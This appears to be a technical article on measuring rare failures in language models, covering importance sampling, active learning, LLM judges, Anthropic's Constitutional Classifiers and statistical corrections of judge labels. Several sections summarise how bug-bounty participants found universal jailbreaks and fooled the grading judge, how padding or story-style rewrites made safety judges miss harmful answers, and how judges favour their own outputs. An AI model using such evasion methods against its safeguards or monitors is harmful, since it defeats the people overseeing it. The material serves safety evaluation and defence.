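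Choosing inputs isn't enough if a model fails only occasionally on the same prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to the answers. A different model, the proposal model, writes answers to the prompt, and the method weights each failure by the original model's probability of writing that answer divided by the proposal model's. A harmful answer that the proposal model is 1,000 times as likely to write as the original model counts as 1/1,000 of a failure.

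There is still a danger of missing a kind of failure, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. The paper recommends a proposal model that makes every kind of failure more likely by a similar factor. If the proposal model often wrote one kind of harmful answer but almost never wrote another, failures would seem easy to find, but the estimated failure rate could be far too low.

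Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model rather than training a proposal model. They pause at intervals, use the model's internal representations to find partial answers that seem likely to become failures, and devote more of the remaining sampling to those answers.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* learns where to sample over several rounds. After each round, it samples more inputs like the ones that failed. This works when the early rounds contain failures. Uesato and colleagues rejected the same approach for their humanoid because they would have needed more than 300,000 episodes just to get started.

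These methods let developers sample fewer inputs or answers, but a person or an automated judge still has to assess each one. If the judge is an LLM, its mistakes carry over into the estimate.

### Teaching a classifier with fewer labels

In active learning, developers use a model to choose which cases people label next, so that the model learns from fewer labels. They train a classifier on the labels they have, use it to score a large pool of unlabelled cases, pick a batch for people to label based on the scores, and retrain the classifier on the enlarged set.

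Uncertainty sampling selects the cases whose classification is least certain, such as those with a score near 0.5. A person's label on a case that already scores 0.99 probably won't change the classifier much. Developers can also train several classifiers and select the cases they classify differently. Diversity sampling selects from many clusters of similar cases, as Casper and colleagues did in the first step of their method.

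Uncertainty sampling has trouble when almost every case is acceptable. In a pool of 100,000 cases with 100 failures, a classifier's scores must add up to about 100 if they are accurate probabilities of failure, so at most about 200 cases can score 0.5. A classifier that could pick out those 200 cases would already be very good. An early classifier has learned from only a few failures, so many of the cases it scores near 0.5 are acceptable but look unusual.

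The estimator may also give an unfamiliar kind of failure a score close to zero, so uncertainty sampling won't select it. People who labelled only cases with scores near 0.5 would never have seen the low-scoring injuries that Redwood's contractors wrote, which were the examples needed to train the filter.

Diversity sampling doesn't depend on the classifier's scores in this way, but it spreads labels over the whole pool. If 99.9% of the pool is acceptable, most of the variety is among acceptable cases. The failures may not form their own clusters. A story about a stabbing, for example, might end up in a cluster of harmless stories about sword practice.

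### OpenAI's moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a classifier to detect content such as threats, harassment and descriptions of self-harm. Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of the user prompts OpenAI sampled, and hateful content with threats in only 0.017%.

One team combined three ways of choosing cases for labelling. It picked some at random, drew some from those that the current classifier scored above a threshold, and took others with scores closest to 0.5. The random cases kept part of the training data similar to real use.

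To test this, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 samples from OpenAI's users and had people label about 2,000 of them. They ran the process once with active learning and once with random selection.

| Content | Share of random samples | Share of samples chosen by active learning | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
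| Any undesired content | 3.4% | 40% | 12 times |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 times |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 times |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 times |

Among about 6,000 new labels, random selection would produce about two examples of hateful threats and active learning about 40. The classifier trained with active learning also improved more in every category. Markov and colleagues report gains of up to tenfold for rare categories, but it's unclear how reliable this figure is. They tested the classifiers on about 5,500 samples from real use, and a random set of that size would contain only one or two hateful threats.

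The comparison also tests all three ways of choosing cases together. Most of the failures may have come from reading high-scoring cases, and if so, we can learn little about uncertainty sampling from the experiment. The researchers didn't try diversity sampling by clusters because it required too much computing, but they adjusted the final selection to make it more varied.

Active learning couldn't find enough examples for every category. Markov and colleagues found little public data to start from for some types of content, such as self-harm, so they had GPT-3 write the first examples. Some rare subcategories still had very few examples after several rounds of active learning. For these, they gave GPT-3 existing examples to imitate and had people label the results, which noticeably improved the classifier. But adding a very large number of machine-written examples without careful labels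 made the classifier worse.

They also used the classifier to choose which human labels to check. Overall agreement is not very informative when failures are rare, so for each category, auditors reviewed ten cases that labellers had flagged and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. Auditors found false positives among the flagged cases, and the high-scoring cases helped them find failures that labellers had missed.

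To find more labelling mistakes, Markov and colleagues periodically split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half, and used it to score the other half. Auditors then checked a random sample of the cases where a classifier disagreed with the human label. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, people relabelled all the cases with a disagreement. This is much cheaper than relabelling every case, but it would miss mistakes that labellers and classifiers both make.

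### Google's expert labels

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, report a more dramatic saving from Google's work on unsafe advertisements. To detect clickbait, for example, which makes up less than 1% of ads, their method works as follows:

1. A language model labels a very large set of ads as clickbait or harmless, using a written description.
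2. The method groups the ads labelled clickbait into clusters, and does the same separately with the ads labelled harmless.
3. Where two clusters with different labels overlap, it finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels.
4. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, the method favours pairs that cover more of the range of ads.
5. Developers train the model on some of the expert labels, test it on the rest, and repeat.

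The method combines uncertainty with diversity, because the pairs are cases the model probably confuses and come from different clusters. About 40% of the cases in the final sets were positive, compared with about 5% in the crowdsourced data.

Krause and Chang compared models trained this way with models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. They measured agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

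| | Crowdsourced labels | Selected expert labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller model, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Smaller model, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Larger model, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Larger model, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65% with only 250 to 450 training examples, and the smaller one did about as well as before with far less data. But both agreed with experts much less than the experts agreed with each other, at 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one.

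The number of training examples fell by a factor of about 220 to 400, although Krause and Chang describe the reduction as three orders of magnitude. The 10,000 in their title refers to larger production models, for which they give no details. The saving in human labels is also smaller. The developers needed about 650 expert-labelled cases for the easier task and 400 for the harder one, including test cases. If two experts labelled each case, that makes about 1,300 and 800 labels, or roughly 75 to 125 times fewer than the crowdsourced set. An expert's label also costs more than a crowd worker's.

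It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing better cases. The crowdsourced labels agreed with the experts at only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so the new labels were much more accurate as well as better chosen. Krause and Chang say that expert agreement has to be above 0.8 for their method to beat crowdsourced data reliably. Training a third set of models on the same number of randomly chosen ads with expert labels would have separated the two effects, but they didn't report doing so.

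### Is random selection good enough?

Two recent comparisons include random selection, and their results differ. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), a language model learned from examples written by a stronger model. Random selection needed 33% to 100% more training data to match the best methods. Uncertainty sampling did well, but two more elaborate methods for choosing diverse examples were hardly better than random selection.

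*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from using active learning to choose which pairs of answers to label. The researchers trained models to be more harmless, more helpful or better at following instructions, using pairs labelled to show which answer was better. Their active learning method first chose the prompts that the model was most uncertain how to answer, then the pairs of answers that differed most in how strongly the model's training favoured them. With the same number of labels, random selection usually did as well or better. The active learning method also made each training cycle take about 20 times as long.

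Active learning did help one of the smaller models, Gemma-2B, keep its general ability during harmlessness training. With random pairs, its average score on standard tests fell by about 10 and 12 percentage points under two of the judges. The score hardly changed with active learning, but the trained model's answers didn't become meaningfully better.

Oh and colleagues tested only one way of choosing cases, on models with at most 7 billion parameters, and other models supplied all the labels. If people supplied the labels, the time spent choosing would matter less, because 20 times the computing may still cost less than an expert's time.

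The task was also very different from finding rare failures. In any pair of answers, one is usually better than the other, so almost every label gives the model useful information. When hateful threats make up 0.03% of samples, people must label over 3,000 random cases, on average, to find one. So random selection can be hard to beat for general training and still be a very expensive way to train a classifier on rare failures.

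## Can a language model label in people's place?

A language model can label a case for a small fraction of what a person charges. On questions of safety, its labels can agree with people's about as well as people's agree with each other. But many of the studies showing this used samples in which failures were common. When failures are rare, a model can agree with people on almost every case and still miss most of the failures.

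### Building an LLM judge

Developers usually build an LLM judge in five steps:

1. Write down what counts as a failure and what doesn't, as they would for human labellers.
2. Add a few labelled examples, sometimes with the reasoning behind each label.
3. Decide whether the model should answer with a verdict or a score.
4. If it gives a score, set a threshold above which a case counts as a failure.
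5. Compare its labels with human labels on new cases, then revise the definition, the examples or the threshold.

People still do the first and last steps, and developers have to repeat the last one, checking that the judge agrees with people, after each change to the judge's prompt. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models' answers respect human rights, found that adding examples to a judge's prompt didn't always improve its agreement with people. The examples mostly changed how readily the judge flagged an answer.

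*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 judges that monitor the AI products of MagicSchool, an education company. The company softened the judges' prompts because the judges raised too many false alarms. To make sure the softer prompts still worked, it kept a set of severe failures that a judge should always flag.

Comparing the judge's labels with human labels can't reveal a bad definition if people and the judge both follow it. For *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 people labelled 3,000 outputs using guidelines that mirrored the judge's prompt. This fairly tests whether the judge applies the rules as people do, but if the rules leave out a kind of harm, both the people and the judge will miss it.

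Anthropic's Constitutional AI popularised this use of models in 2022 by replacing human labels for harmlessness with those of a model that applied a list of written principles. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) note in *RLTHF* that such AI feedback depends heavily on the prompt, the difficulty of the task and the labelling model's biases. Developers now also use models to score safety tests, monitor systems in use and write training cases.

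### Training data from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained almost entirely on cases written by a model (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The researchers built them to stop people from getting Claude, Anthropic's model, to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

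They had first tried training models on successful attacks, as in ordinary adversarial training, but the lessons didn't carry over reliably, for example from text to code. The new method works as follows:

1. People write a "constitution", which lists kinds of restricted and permitted content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
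2. A model without harmlessness training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Other models and programs vary these texts by translating them, rephrasing them or adding known jailbreak techniques. A model also invents new attacks.
4. Developers train one classifier to check the user's request and another to check Claude's answer while Claude is writing it. If a score passes the threshold, the system blocks the exchange.

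Nobody has to label the texts, because a model wrote each one to be either harmful or harmless. To cover a new danger, people revise the constitution and the models write new data. Markov and colleagues found in 2022 that large amounts of carelessly labelled machine-written text made their classifier worse. Sharma and colleagues, using newer models, found instead that their classifiers generally improved with more data and more variation.

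The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that blocked the most jailbreak attempts without exceeding set limits on refusals of harmless requests. One limit was an increase of half a percentage point in refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

### What people tested

People did little of the labelling of the training data, but they spent thousands of hours attacking the resulting system. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find one strategy that made a guarded Claude answer ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They were paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour.

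None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was unusable in a real product.

A later version was practical, adding 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not used in training, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. But programs and models generated these attempts, and a model graded the answers. The bug bounty had tested only the earlier, impractical prototype.

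An LLM judge also graded the bug bounty, and it was the easiest part of the system to beat. It compared each answer with a list of points that a harmful answer would contain. Many of the most successful participants got answers that covered some of these points just by being very long, or reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

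The paper reports no universal jailbreak, apart from one apparent success that it attributes to a flaw in how Anthropic had deployed the classifiers, but Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* states that participants found one. Further testing showed that universal jailbreaks are possible against this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four attacks that got a system of the same design to answer every target question with at least half the detail. Finding one such attack took 27 hours on average.

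### The cheaper successor

Some of these attacks disguised the answer to look harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to read each answer together with the request. This "exchange classifier" was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it that passed on only suspicious exchanges.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from Claude's internal activations. Claude computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the larger classifier.

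| System | Computing cost, relative to the original design | Real traffic refused | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original design | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

A vulnerability counted as serious if one attack got detailed answers to more than five of the target questions. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak.

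The final system certainly saves computing, but the evidence that it is also the safest is weaker. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

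Cunningham and colleagues' refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table, which they measured for their own version of the original design. This comparison is fairer than the one they make with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper.

### How often judges and people agree

Newer studies mostly find that model judges and people agree on safety in 80% to 90% of cases. In *DailySafe* (2026), which tests models on everyday situations with images, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human safety verdict on 269 of 300 conversations. The researchers inspected the disagreements before settling on this figure. If they corrected human mistakes in those conversations but didn't recheck the ones where the model and people agreed, the figure is somewhat too high.

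People also disagree with each other, so the agreement between two people is a useful standard for a model judge. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people gave the same label to 88.9% of 90 responses, and the judge matched individual people 86.7% of the time. On a balanced sample of 80 cases, *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that two model judges agreed with three people at least as well as the people agreed with each other.

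People agree with a language model's labels less often on borderline cases. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a language model wrote safety labels, and ten people checked each label in a sample. Individual people agreed with 81.6% of the labels overall, but only 72.6% of those on responses that the researchers had deliberately placed near the boundary of a rule. The subject also matters. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language-model judges were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

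### Why high agreement can hide missed failures

Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are failures, and people have labelled every case correctly. The table compares three imaginary judges. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a judge catches and the share of acceptable cases it passes.

| Judge | Failures caught | Acceptable cases flagged | Agreement with people | Balanced accuracy |
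| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 50% |
| Cautious about flagging | 50 | 100 | 99.85% | 75% |
| Quick to flag | 90 | 999 | 99.0% | 94.5% |

The judge that catches no failures has the highest agreement. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing a judge by the measure in the last column, which ranks that judge last here. But the measure can't replace the two error rates, as the paper warns. The judge that scores best on it flagged 1,089 cases, and 92% of those flags are wrong. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* describes the same problem at MagicSchool, where a false positive rate of just 1% made the real failures hard to find among the false alarms.

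A small pilot in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that agreement rates can be misleading. The language model judge agreed with the author's safety labels on 72.2% of 54 outputs but caught none of the 11 risky ones. A judge that passed every output would have agreed on 79.6%. The pilot used a small model run locally, and stronger models should do better.

Larger judges can also tend to pass failures. In *UDHRBench*, three of the four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. For one of them, Fanar, missed violations outnumbered false flags by as much as twenty to one. The fourth judge, ChatGPT, flagged too much. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, argues that developers should measure how many failures a judge misses and correct the quality they report to account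 for them.

But measuring this requires failures that people have already found. By the 3/n rule, a developer who wants 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 10% of failures must test it on 30 failures and see it catch them all. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, people have to read about 30,000 random cases to find 30. Paying them the $12.66 per transcript that *TRAIL*'s annotators earned would cost about $380,000. At the same failure rate, a sample of 300 random cases, as in *DailySafe*, would usually contain no failures.

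Reading only the cases that the judge flags is much cheaper, but it reveals only the judge's false positives, not the failures it misses. People can also write failures for the test, as Redwood's contractors did, but a judge that catches those may still miss failures that the system produces in use.

### Style and unfamiliar outputs

A judge's error rates can change when the outputs change, even if people would label them the same way. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models built to judge safety. They had another model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in the style of a story. People gave the rewritten answers the same labels as the originals.

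| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original style | Harmful answers missed, as stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% |

There were only 50 harmful answers, so HarmBench's increase amounts to 12 more misses. HarmBench, ShieldGemma and WildGuard also wrongly flagged fewer safe answers in this style, so the stories made them more lenient in general. Turning the answers into bullet points hardly affected any of the judges.

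Deliberate changes to the answers caused more errors. When Eiras and colleagues added harmless text before and after each answer, WildGuard missed every harmful one, although it had been the most accurate judge on the original answers. Testing it only on ordinary answers would not have revealed this weakness.

Searching for failures often produces strange text, such as the tool-written stories in Redwood's project. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested language-model judges on outputs from four open models under attack. People labelled 6,642 outputs that one judge had flagged as harmful and found only 22% of them harmful.

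The researchers then tried four other judges on a selection of the outputs, half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and changing their thresholds didn't fix this. Using several judges together didn't help much either, because they tended to make the same mistakes, and on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

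This test was unusually hard because one judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless output in it, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary outputs. People labelled only flagged outputs, so the study also can't show how many failures that judge missed. All the judges were older open models, and stronger models may judge odd text more accurately. Still, high agreement with people on ordinary outputs isn't enough evidence to trust a judge on the results of an attack.

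### Judging a close relative

Developers often judge a model's outputs with a model from the same company, which may make the judge too lenient. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge the same action more favourably when it appears to be their own. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer, where a missed failure matters most. The paper also cites earlier work in which models preferred text from similar models, perhaps because they give higher scores to text they find predictable.

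The bias doesn't always appear. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared two judges on text written by a small Qwen model. The larger Qwen judge scored about the same as one from another developer, DeepSeek, with no sign that it favoured the smaller Qwen model's text. Using a judge from a different developer is still an easy precaution. Hiding an output's source may also help, but it can't remove a preference for familiar wording.

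### Sending uncertain cases to people

Developers can let the judge label the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls this the dominant way of combining judges and people. The method in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) passes uncertain cases to stronger models instead. On part of a collection of chatbot comparisons, it guaranteed over 80% agreement with people while labelling almost 80% of the cases.

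The difficulty is deciding how confident is confident enough. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, set the threshold from data:

1. The model labels every case and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a small random sample.
3. For each possible threshold, the method uses the sample to calculate an upper bound on the share of all cases that the model would label wrongly and keep.
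4. It picks the highest threshold before this bound exceeds the developer's limit.
5. Experts label every case at or above the threshold.

With a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, the final labels contain at most 5% errors in at least 95% of runs. This holds even if the uncertainty scores are poor, but experts then have to label more cases. (The calculation treats the experts' labels as correct.)

Candès and colleagues tested the method on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They compared it with a rule that accepts any label the model gives a confidence above 90%.

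| Task | Errors with GPT-4o alone | Expert labels saved by the method | Expert labels saved by the 90% rule | Errors with the 90% rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political bias of articles | 38% | 14% | 18% | 3% |
| Headlines on global warming | 25% | 28% | 63% | 10% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 18% | 50% | 7% |

The 90% rule saved more labels, but it broke the 5% limit on two of the three tasks, and a developer without expert labels couldn't have known which two. The guaranteed savings were modest, since experts still labelled at least 72% of the cases. On political bias, GPT-4o alone saved 14% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, but a program that learned which of the two to use for each article saved 42%. *HyPAC* (2026) extends the idea by choosing thresholds that minimise the total cost of labelling.

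A limit on total errors does almost nothing to ensure that a judge catches rare failures. If 0.1% of cases are failures, a judge that confidently passes every case is wrong only 0.1% of the time, so it meets a 5% limit without catching any failures. Developers could instead limit the share of failures missed, but experts would then need to label a sample with enough failures in it, which would again require the 30,000 labels.

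### Keeping 6% of the human labels

Xu and colleagues saved far more human labels on a different task, deciding which of two answers people prefer. Their method also uses people's corrections. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers use those labels to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then rank the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the answer GPT-4o picked than the other one.

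When the two agree strongly, the method keeps the label because it is probably right. It reverses the labels with the strongest disagreement, which are probably wrong, without human review. People label the pairs ranked just above these. The researchers then retrain the reward model on the human labels and the most reliable machine labels, and repeat the process.

On one dataset, GPT-4o agreed with people 74.7% of the time, while the reward model, with 6% of the human labels, agreed 89.6% of the time. On another, 7% of the human labels raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then used the reward model to label all the pairs and trained a language model on those labels. The table shows how often the trained model's answer beat the starting model's.

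| Source of the training labels | Assistant conversations | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% of human labels on chosen pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People alone | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The chosen human labels did slightly better than a full set of human labels, which Xu and colleagues attribute to mistakes in the full set that their method filtered out. Another LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided these comparisons, so the small lead over the full set doesn't prove much. The lead over random pairs is compatible with Oh and colleagues' finding that random selection is hard to beat, because they were choosing which pairs to label at all. Here every pair already has a label, and people spend their time on the labels most likely to be wrong.

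Candès and colleagues saved much less human labeling, partly because they promised more accurate labels. The reward models of Xu and colleagues still disagreed with people on about one pair in ten, twice the 5% limit. That error rate can be good enough for preferences, but a filter for rare failures might learn nothing about one kind of failure if its few examples had the wrong labels.

### Errors that never reach a person

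Routing relies on the judge being less confident when it is wrong, and judges often aren't. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o mostly reported confidence of 90% to 100% but were right much less often. Safety classifiers can also give misleading probabilities, even when they rank cases well. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often they were wrong with more than 90% confidence, and some of the most accurate classifiers did poorly.

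Suppose a judge labels 100,000 cases, 100 of them failures, and sends people the 5,000 it is least certain about. It doesn't recognise one kind of failure, which accounts for 30 of the 100, and labels all 30 acceptable with high confidence. People never see those 30, so they find at most 70 failures. If developers train a new judge on the combined labels, it learns to treat the other 30 as acceptable.

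To catch such errors, people have to read some of the confident cases too. Xu and colleagues had people check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, drawn from those with the most reliable labels, to make sure that GPT-4o was broadly doing the task as intended. In the example, 0.1% of the confident cases is 95, and reading them gives people about a 3% chance of seeing any of the 30 missed failures. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 9,500, nearly twice as many as the judge sent them. A random audit of this kind can also correct the estimated failure rate, but it would leave most of the 30 failures in the data with the wrong label.

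## How can a few human labels correct many machine labels?

People can correct a failure rate estimated from a machine judge's labels without finding most of the judge's mistakes. They label a random sample, measure how often the judge misses failures and how often it flags acceptable outputs, and adjust the rate for both errors.

Suppose an LLM judge labels 100,000 outputs and flags 3% of them. People then read a random 1,000 of the same outputs.

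| | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People labelled it a failure | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| People labelled it acceptable | 14 | 964 | 978 |
| Total | 32 | 968 | 1,000 |

From the human labels alone, the failure rate is 2.2%. The standard error is 0.46 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 1.3% and 3.1%. The judge's 100,000 labels can narrow this range, but only after developers have allowed for its errors. (If people's own labels are wrong, the correction reproduces their mistakes.)

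### Why more machine labels don't help

The judge's figure of 3% has a standard error of only 0.05 points. But it measures how often the judge flags outputs, which is different from how often the model fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation between the two:

share flagged = θ × t + (1 − θ) × f

Here θ is the true failure rate, t is the share of failures that the judge catches, and f is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. In the sample, t is 18/22, or 82%, and f is 14/978, or 1.4%. If θ is 2%, the judge rightly flags 1.6% of all outputs and wrongly flags another 1.4%, so it reports a failure rate of 3.0%. Having the judge label ten million more outputs would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2%.

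As with people's false flags, the error is much worse when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the same judge would flag about 1.5% of outputs, which is 15 times the true rate.

Uncorrected machine labels can also rank models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this happens when a yes-or-no classifier judges others that get right everything it gets right. Those classifiers disagree with the judge only where the judge is wrong, so each additional correct answer lowers their score and the ranking is exactly reversed.

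High agreement with people doesn't rule out such mistakes. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated a developer comparing two prompts for an AI that writes feedback. The judge tended to give longer answers higher scores, and the new prompt made answers shorter. The judge's scores agreed well with human ones (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but showed no difference between the prompts. After a correction based on 15 human labels per prompt, the new prompt scored 1.43 points higher out of 25 (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32).

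### Adjusting for the two error rates

The simplest correction solves Fiedler's equation for the failure rate:

θ = (share flagged − f) / (t − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method from epidemiology. In the example, it gives (3.0% − 1.43%) / (81.8% − 1.43%), or about 1.95%.

The standard error is about 0.51 points, slightly larger than with the human labels alone. The formula uses the sample only to measure the judge's error rates and doesn't use the sample's own failure count, 22 out of 1,000 outputs. It also becomes unstable when t − f, known as Youden's J, is small. J is 0.80 here, but if it were 0.1, any error in the share flagged would grow tenfold.

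The method is still attractive because developers can, in principle, measure t and f once and use them for every later model. But this works only if the judge has the same error rates on each model's outputs. Suppose developers retrain the model and 2% of its outputs are still failures, but the failures are subtler and the judge catches only 40% of them. The judge now flags 2.2% of outputs. With the old error rates, the formula gives a failure rate of about 1%, and the developers wrongly conclude that they have halved it.

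Fiedler found a real case of this kind while comparing two small language models on exam questions. On the biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. In simulations where J differed by 0.3 between models, the correction did worse than the raw labels. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates, which reduces the number of human labels saved.

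### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need separate error rates. If a failure counts as 1 and an acceptable output as 0, the estimate is

(mean judge label on all outputs) + (mean of human label minus judge label on the sample)

which gives 3.0% + (2.2% − 3.2%) = 2.0%.

On average over many random samples, the judge flags the same share of the sample as of all outputs, so these two terms cancel and leave the mean human label. The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the judge is, as long as people read a random sample of the current model's outputs.

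The variance (the square of the standard error) is

Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

with N machine labels and n human ones. The first part is tiny because N is 100,000. The second depends on the 18 outputs in the sample on which people and the judge disagreed. The standard error comes to 0.43 points, hardly better than the 0.46 from human labels alone.

The plain correction can even do worse than human labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that, with plentiful machine labels, this happens when Var(judge) is more than twice the covariance between the judge's labels and people's. For rare failures, that is roughly when over half of the judge's flags are wrong. In the example, 14 of 32 flags were wrong. If 18 of 36 had been wrong, the developers would have done slightly better to ignore the judge.

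### Giving the judge a weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the judge's labels a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean on the sample + λ × (judge mean on all outputs − judge mean on the sample)

With λ = 0, this uses only the human labels. With λ = 1, it is the plain correction.

In the example, a sensible weight for each flag is about 0.56. People found failures in 56% of the flagged outputs in the sample but in only 0.4% of the others, so flagged outputs were about 56 percentage points more likely to have a failure. A random 1,000 outputs should contain about 30 flags, and this sample contained 32. The two extra flags account for about 1.1 of the 22 failures, and subtracting those leaves about 20.9, or 2.1%. The plain correction subtracts too many because it counts the two extra flags as two failures.

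The best weight is

λ = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge))

or about 0.55 here. The last column of the table shows how many randomly chosen human labels would give the same standard error without a judge.

| Method | Estimated failure rate | Standard error, in points | Equivalent human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 2.2% | 0.46 | 1,000 |
| Adjusting for the two error rates | 2.0% | 0.51 | 830 |
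| Plain prediction-powered inference | 2.0% | 0.43 | 1,180 |
| Tuned version | 2.1% | 0.35 | 1,800 |

If the judge is useless, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The tuned version is therefore never worse than human labels alone when samples are large. The guarantee is weaker for small samples because developers have to estimate λ from the same few human labels.

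### Why the saving depends on correlation

When N is very large, nearly all the random error comes from the human-labelled sample. If h is the human label and j the judge's, the variance of the tuned estimate is then 1/n times

Var(h − λj) = Var(h) − 2λ Cov(h, j) + λ² Var(j)

This is smallest when λ = Cov(h, j) / Var(j). Putting that value back in leaves

Var(h) − Cov(h, j)² / Var(j) = Var(h) × (1 − ρ²)

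where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. Human labels alone have variance Var(h)/n, so adding the judge is like multiplying the number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²). In the example, ρ is 0.67 and ρ² is 0.45, which gives the factor of 1.8. Dorner and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels on random samples, no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better.

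For rare failures, there is a convenient approximation:

ρ² ≈ (share of failures the judge catches) × (share of its flags that are right)

Here that is 0.82 × 0.56, or 0.46. Both shares must be high for a judge to help much. Of the three imaginary judges compared earlier, the one that was quick to flag has a ρ² of only 0.07 because most of its flags are wrong, so using it helps as much as having 8% more human labels. Using the cautious one helps as much as having 20% more, although its balanced accuracy is much lower.

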